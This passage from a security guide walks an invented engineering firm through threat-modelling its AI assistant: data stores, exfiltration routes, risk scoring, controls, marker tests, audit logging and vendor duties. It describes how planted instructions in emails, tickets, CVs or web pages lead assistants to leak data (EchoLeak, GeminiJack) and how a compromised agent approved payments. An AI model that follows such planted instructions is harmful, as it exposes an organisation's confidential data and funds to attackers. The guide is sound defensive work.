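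Secrecy labels based on existing permissions inherit any oversharing, so they protect too little. *SPIDES* notes that labelling data as more secret than it is makes the system too strict. The system also can't always tell apart recipients on the same website, so it may allow a message to the wrong person there.

These designs also need someone to write their policies. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a newer way of controlling what data a tool can pass on, and says that its main burden is writing labels and clearances, as it is for FIDES and CaMeL. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's prototype, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels, and write or choose a policy for it. A company that connects ten systems with eight tools each would have to do this for 80 tools. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* adds that when another company runs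 a tool, the software has to treat whatever the tool returns as cautiously as possible, which makes the tool less useful.

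## How does a security team rewrite its threat model?

No company can afford every control for every employee, so a security team has to find out where its own assistant is most exposed. It can do this in eight steps:

1. List every store the assistant can search and everyone who can write to it, including outsiders.
2. List what each class of user can reach.
3. List every exfiltration channel and every action the assistant can take.
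4. Mark each combination in which untrusted content, sensitive data and a way out meet.
5. Rank these combinations by harm and ease.
6. Assign a control to each, and record whether it is deterministic or probabilistic.
7. Test the controls by planting harmless marker content.
8. Repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a connector, tool or memory feature.

The engineering firm in the example below and all its figures are invented. It has 2,000 staff and one assistant, which searches the firm's mail, calendars, files and customer tickets. The assistant can also send emails, answer tickets, create files, run code, search the web and remember facts about its users.

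### Stores, people and exits

The team begins by asking how text gets into each store:

| Store | Who can save to it | How an outsider's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Anyone with an email address | Directly |
| Calendars | Anyone who can send an invitation | Directly |
| Project sites | 1,400 staff and 160 guests from partner firms | Guests write it |
| Customer tickets | Customers and support staff | Through a web form |
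| HR files | 25 HR staff | In applicants' CVs |
| Finance files | 60 finance staff | In suppliers' invoices |
| Published policies | 12 editors | Only if an editor copies it |
| Assistant's memory | The assistant | If the assistant saves something it has read |

Only a few employees can save anything to the HR and finance files, but they spend much of their day saving documents that outsiders wrote. An access list shows who can save files, not who wrote them, so the team has to ask each department where its files come from. It learns that outsiders' text routinely reaches seven of the eight stores.

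Next, the team sorts the staff by what they can reach:

| Class of user | People | Sensitive data within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and project staff | 1,400 | Designs and budgets for their own projects |
| Sales and support | 420 | Customers' contracts and tickets |
| Finance | 60 | Accounts, bank details, payroll |
| HR | 25 | Salaries, health records, redundancy plans |
| Executives and their assistants | 35 | Board papers, merger talks, most budgets |
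| IT | 60 | System documentation, some login details |

This table shows what people should be able to reach. To find out what they can actually reach, a tester signs in with a test account for each class and asks the assistant for things that class shouldn't see. Using the engineer's account, the tester finds a salary list and a folder of board papers.

The team lists the assistant's seven exfiltration channels, or exits: images in answers, links in answers, emails, ticket replies, files it creates, code it runs and web searches. The team also lists actions that send nothing out, such as saving a memory, because these can still do harm.

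### Which combinations matter

Seven stores, six classes of user and seven exits give 294 combinations. For each one, the team asks whether a single conversation could retrieve an outsider's text, reach something sensitive and use the exit. Far too many meet all three conditions to handle one by one, so the team groups those that the same control would block. It then adds two routes that this question does not cover. The salary list can reach the wrong employee without an attacker, and a false bank account number can cost the firm money without any data leaving.

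The team scores harm from 1 to 3. To score how easy an attack is, it borrows a scale from MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) sorts techniques into three levels of maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. The team scores these 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

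Maturity measures how much evidence exists for a technique, not exactly how easy it is, so the team adjusts the scores for local conditions. It raises the score for the ticket route by one because a customer sees the assistant's reply and can keep trying. It lowers the score for the guest document route by one because the attacker first needs a guest account.

| Route before controls | Harm | Ease | Score |
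|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's ordinary question → overshared salary list or board papers | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| External email → finance and executive files → image or link | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Applicant's CV → HR files → emailed reply | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Supplier's email → false bank details → payment | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Customer's ticket → other customers' tickets → automatic reply | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Web page or prefilled link → memory → later answers | 2 | 3 | 6 |
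| External email → project files → image or link | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Guest's document → project files → created file or running code | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The route with the highest score involves no attacker. Five other routes tie with each other, as tends to happen with such a coarse scale, so the team takes the more harmful ones first.

Counts of public incidents may not show which threats matter most to a particular organisation. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* collects 36 cases, 20 of them real incidents and 16 research. Six involve the abuse of tools or agents, six involve compromised software suppliers, and five involve indirect prompt injection. Intrinsec, a security company, concludes that the first two are the most important current risks. But it chose the cases for being outstanding and relevant, so the totals partly reflect what it found interesting. Some of the supplier attacks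 are also much less of a threat to a firm that writes none of its own AI software.

### Choosing the controls

Before it starts, the team requires at least one deterministic control on every route with a harm of 3, because an attacker can keep rewording an email until a classifier misses it.

| Route after controls | Control | Type | Harm | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshared salary list and board papers | Correct the permissions; hide both sites from the assistant until their owners have checked them | Deterministic | 3 | 1 | 3 |
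| External email → finance and executive files | Keep external email out of the assistant for these 95 people; load no remote images and show outside links as plain text | Deterministic | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Applicant's CV → HR files | Use a separate assistant for CVs, with no access to other HR files | Deterministic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Supplier's email → false bank details | Pay only accounts in the supplier register; phone the supplier before changing it | Deterministic payment check; the call depends on a person | 3 | 1 | 3 |
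| Customer's ticket → other customers' tickets | Let the assistant read only the tickets of the customer it is answering | Deterministic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Web page or prefilled link → memory | Switch memory off | Deterministic | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| External email → project files | Load no remote images and show outside links as plain text; use the vendor's classifier | Deterministic, plus probabilistic | 2 | 1 | 2 |
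| Guest's document → project files | Rely on the vendor's sandbox and classifier | Deterministic according to the vendor, plus probabilistic | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Some controls limit the harm an attack can do rather than making it harder. David C recommends that an LLM reading text from some party drop to that party's privileges, and the firm applies this rule to tickets. A hostile ticket is just as likely to fool the assistant as before, but the assistant can now reveal only the sender's own tickets. The firm doesn't apply the rule elsewhere because it would make the assistant almost useless for an executive who wants a customer's email compared with the sales figures.

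The restriction mainly affects the 95 people in finance and the executive offices, who can no longer ask for a summary of a supplier's or customer's emails. They will probably ask for an exception. It helps if a named executive has to sign it, since the exception raises the route's score back to 6.

An attack with an ease of 1, the lowest score, may still be possible. Copies of the salary list may still be in people's mailboxes, and an employee who forwards an outsider's email to the finance director turns it into internal mail. The table's scores also apply only if the assistant has a setting for each control. If a product can't block remote images, for example, that route stays open, and the customer has to remove the sensitive data or the untrusted content instead.

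### Testing with harmless markers

To test the repaired permissions, the team saves a dummy salary list to the HR site. The list contains a marker, an invented phrase that appears nowhere else in the firm's data. The team then asks the assistant about salaries from every test account. If the engineer's account gets the phrase back, the control has failed.

For the image control, a tester asks the assistant to include a picture from a server the firm owns, then checks whether that server received a request. This test doesn't need a planted instruction because it only measures whether the application will load the picture.

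A single failure shows that a deterministic control isn't working, but for the classifier the team has to estimate a failure rate. It sends a test mailbox 60 external emails, each with a harmless instruction to include an agreed word in any summary, and counts how often the word appears. Even if the word never appears, the true rate could still be about 5%. A real attacker would also write better emails, so the measured rate is at best a lower limit on the attacker's success rate.

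MITRE has begun to supply such tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and build it into Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers. The team should run any tests on accounts with dummy data and check what the vendor's terms allow.

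### When to do it again

A threat model goes out of date whenever the assistant gains an ability. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026, describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

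The invented firm meets a milder version six months later, when it lets the assistant book meetings with people outside the company. Without a review, nobody would have noticed that this creates an eighth exit, because an invitation can carry data in its title or description. The new exit adds 42 combinations, one for each pairing of seven stores and six classes of user. Requiring approval for every invitation to an outsider covers nearly all of them, so the review takes an afternoon.

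The vendor makes some changes without the firm asking for them, so someone has to read the vendor's release notes every month, and the team has to repeat its marker tests after each model upgrade.

### What the published frameworks add

The published frameworks are most useful for finding gaps in the firm's matrix. They can't replace it, because they don't include which data stores the firm has connected or who can write to them.

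STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is the oldest threat-modelling method in common use. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and a team checks each part of a system for all six. Repudiation means being able to deny having done something, so checking for it reminds the team to protect logs too. The method is less suited to planted instructions. EchoLeak involved tampering with the context, elevation of privilege and information disclosure, all through one email that the mail system handled correctly. A team that checks the mail server and the file store separately can miss the risk that arises when an assistant reads the contents of both together.

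MITRE ATLAS is closer to the problem. Cunningham and Dotter report that by May 2026 a project with MITRE's industry partners had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that MITRE had begun updating it monthly. Intrinsec shows how a team can use the catalogue by filing GeminiJack under two ATLAS techniques (indirect prompt injection and the display of a model's response) and two from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions (collecting data from company stores and sending it out through a web service). Each technique suggests where to put a control. ATLAS gives little help with an employee who finds a redundancy plan by accident, because it describes what adversaries do.

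The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two top-ten lists of risks. SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for LLM applications. The top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The other seven risks are, in order, compromised suppliers, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use that runs up costs, false information, leaks of hidden context, flaws in how text is stored as vectors, and unsafe handling of the model's output.

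OWASP's ranking needs to be read with some care. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not be in the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or victims didn't notice them. Expert opinion matches incident records much more closely on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says the match is clearest on excessive agency. That supports the invented firm's decision to spend more effort on permissions and actions than on filters.

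OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025. The first entry is agent goal hijack, and OWASP (2025) gives the example of copilots that hidden prompts turned into "silent exfiltration engines". FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the other entries, which include memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The LLM list may be enough for an assistant that only answers questions. The invented firm needs both lists because its assistant sends emails and answers tickets.

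Chu criticises most existing schemes for sorting threats by type of attack without showing which component is vulnerable or how long the harm takes to appear. He instead divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory, tools and governance, and adds four time scales. He also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, also divides agent systems into seven layers and is most useful when several agents work together. It has no equivalent of Chu's time scales, but a team can add a column to its matrix for how long planted text could keep working, which may be months for text planted in memory.

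Official guidance is more about duties than attacks. TS 104 223, a baseline from the European standards body ETSI, sets security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement and divides them among developers, system operators and others. ETSI later adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223. David C arranges his advice around this baseline. The 2025 edition of the machine learning attack taxonomy from NIST, the American standards agency, sorts attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker aims to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The taxonomy gives a security team agreed terms for these attacks but does not list settings to change.

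The six agencies, which include America's CISA and NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, give the most restrictive guidance. They recommend never giving an AI agent broad access to sensitive data, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most of what companies buy an organisation-wide assistant to do. The advice covers systems that act with some independence, so it applies less strongly to a product that only answers questions. A firm that exceeds the agencies' limits should at least record which ones and why.

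| Framework | Most useful for | What the team still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Checking each component for six kinds of failure | Where retrieved text could act as an instruction |
| MITRE ATLAS | Estimating ease; finding test cases | Accidental disclosure |
| OWASP lists | Checking that no common risk is missing | Which users and stores each risk affects |
| MAESTRO | Systems made of several agents | Harm that appears weeks later |
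| ETSI baseline | Dividing duties over a system's life | How a particular hosted product behaves |
| NIST taxonomy | Shared terms | Priorities and settings |
| CISA and partners | Limits on access and independence | How to handle sensitive work that goes ahead anyway |

A team with little time could start with the OWASP lists and then use ATLAS for scoring. In September 2026, OWASP announced a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance with other security and compliance frameworks, so the team need not fill in the same information repeatedly. The agencies advise managing AI risks within a company's existing security framework, so the matrix belongs in the same risk register that covers the firm's laptops and payroll system.

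### What to log

If the controls fail, an investigator needs a log of the prompt, the answer, every item the assistant retrieved, and every outbound request or action, including those the software blocked. The log should also record changes to memories, permissions and agent settings.

Microsoft's audit log covers much of the middle part. For each Copilot interaction, it records the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels, and whether Copilot read, created or changed them. It also records whether a policy blocked access and whether the XPIA classifier detected an injection in a particular item. The classifier result is useful for finding failed attacks, but it would presumably show no injection for an attack that got past the classifier, as EchoLeak did.

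Microsoft's documents seem to disagree about whether audit logs contain the text of AI conversations. One says that the audit log captures prompts and responses, but Microsoft's incident response playbook, as quoted in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, says that "audit logs do not store full prompt and response text". The playbook is the better guide, because the published record format identifies each message by number and has no field for its text. Investigators have to get the text from eDiscovery or from another Microsoft tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI. The latter shows it only if the company has the right permissions and policies enabled, so it is better to check them before a leak.

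The common fields that Microsoft lists for its audit log don't include the addresses of images or links in an answer. A company can partly fill this gap with logs from its browsers and network, but it cannot see requests that start on the vendor's servers.

A company must also keep its logs long enough to investigate a flaw when it learns of one. Vendors have taken up to four or five months to repair some of these flaws, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days may no longer have the records it needs. Microsoft keeps the records for other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges for them by volume. Complete transcripts also create a new store of secrets. Intrinsec found two real incidents in which logs or transcripts leaked, so few people should be able to open them, and the assistant should not be able to search them.

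Even a complete log can be misleading. In the agencies' scenario, the attacker's payments appeared under the name of a trusted agent, so the records looked legitimate. An investigator would need to know both which account made each payment and whose text led to it.

### The log that left things out

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking for a summary without a link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have gone through the company's documents without leaving the usual entries in the log.

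Korman found the flaw by accident while testing his own company's software, which suggests that ordinary users had triggered it too. Bargury had reported it to Microsoft a year earlier. Microsoft released a full fix on 17 August 2025 and rated the flaw "important", but gave it no CVE number. It told Korman that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no plans to inform them. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had told neither those affected nor the public.

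Pistachio benefits from publicity about the flaw because it sells a product that detects suspicious behaviour by employees, but Microsoft accepted and fixed the flaw. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many log entries are missing. Any company that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 should treat the lack of a log entry from that period as only weak evidence that nobody read a file.

The flaw suggests that what went into the log depended on how Copilot presented its answer. A sounder design would log each access when the file store returns the text, regardless of how the answer is presented. Customers can't make that change, but they can check for missing log entries. After each marker test, the invented firm's team searches the audit log for the dummy file. The team tries several kinds of request, because logging may work for one and fail for another.

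A later case shows that one successful check is not enough. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the audit log left out four kinds of change to Copilot Studio agents that Microsoft's documentation said it recorded. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the changed agent, all without a record. Outsiders could then have questioned the agent anonymously, and Microsoft's normal interaction log would not have recorded it because that log requires a signed-in user.

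Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four events were again missing from its tests. The two events still appeared only some of the time when Datadog published its findings the following March, although Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Entries can arrive late, so Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that an event was missing, and any team that repeats the test should do the same.

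### Dividing the work with the vendor

Intrinsec notes that the customer of a hosted copilot mainly controls its configuration, the data it can access, and its governance. The vendor runs everything else. This suggests the following division:

| Task | Customer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and labels | Sets and reviews them | Enforces them in every search |
| Connectors and tools | Decides which to switch on | Provides a separate switch for each |
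| Planted instructions | Limits what outsiders' text can reach | Trains the model and runs the classifiers |
| Ways out | Uses the available settings; watches its own network | Secures the display, the approved services and the sandbox |
| Logs | Switches them on, keeps them and tests them | Records every item read and every request from its servers |
| Flaws | Looks for past damage | Repairs the flaw and tells customers when they were exposed |

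The customer can test most of its own column with markers, but it can't inspect the vendor's classifier, check which addresses an approved service will fetch, or confirm that deleted text is gone from every cache. The invented firm marks such protections, including the sandbox, as "vendor's claim" in its matrix so that they don't look as reliable as a permission the team has tested.

Questions to a vendor should ask for something specific:

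- Which protections does ordinary software enforce, and which depend on a model's judgement?
- Which approved services will fetch an address that someone else has chosen?
- What can the machine that runs the sandbox connect to?
- Does the log include items that the assistant read but did not cite?
- How often did attackers who adapted to the defences succeed against the whole product, as opposed to the model alone?
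- Are new tools and memory features off until an administrator enables them?
- Will the vendor tell customers about a flaw it has fixed on its own servers, and give the dates?

A firm with 2,000 employees has little power to change a large vendor's contract, and may get only a link to the documentation in reply to its questions. The team can still score a route when a question goes unanswered. For example, if the vendor won't say where the sandbox machine can connect, the team should assume it can reach the internet.

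### When the repair happens on the vendor's servers

When the vendor of a hosted assistant repairs a flaw, the customer's security team still has to find out whether the flaw affected its own data, because the repair prevents only future leaks. Unlike ordinary software, which the team updates and checks itself, a hosted assistant may have been repaired weeks before the team learns of the flaw. Since there is nothing to install, the team can easily close the ticket without investigating.

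Suppose a researcher reports a flaw like EchoLeak on 1 December, and the invented firm's vendor announces a fix on 1 March. The team first copies its logs so that the oldest entries don't expire during the investigation. It then searches all 180 days of them, back to early September, because the flaw may have existed long before the report.

Employees had about 500,000 conversations with the assistant in that time. In 60,000 of them, the assistant retrieved something from outside the firm, and in 900 of those it also read a file labelled confidential. Only 14 of the 900 involved a sender the firm had never dealt with, and the team reads those first. The other 886 could still include attacks, since an attacker may have used a real supplier's account. The 900 also leave out conversations where the assistant read confidential files that nobody had labelled.

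For each suspicious conversation, the team lists every item the assistant read. Microsoft's playbook uses the same list to estimate the "blast radius", or how much data an incident may have exposed. The team changes any passwords that appear in those items, removes the planted email from every mailbox, and checks for false memories and for documents that copied the planted text. It also asks the vendor which requests the vendor's servers made during the 14 conversations.

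When a researcher publishes a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, the customer can temporarily remove something the attack needs, for example by keeping external email out of the assistant for everyone or switching off the tool that leaks data. The customer should decide in advance who may do this, because employees will soon complain that their summaries are incomplete. The restriction stays until the security team's own tests pass.

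Security teams often track new flaws by CVE number, but the audit-log flaw never had one, so the team should also watch the vendor's service notices and the blogs of researchers who test its product. If the vendor can't or won't supply its server records for the 14 conversations, the incident report should say that the firm could not determine whether data left.
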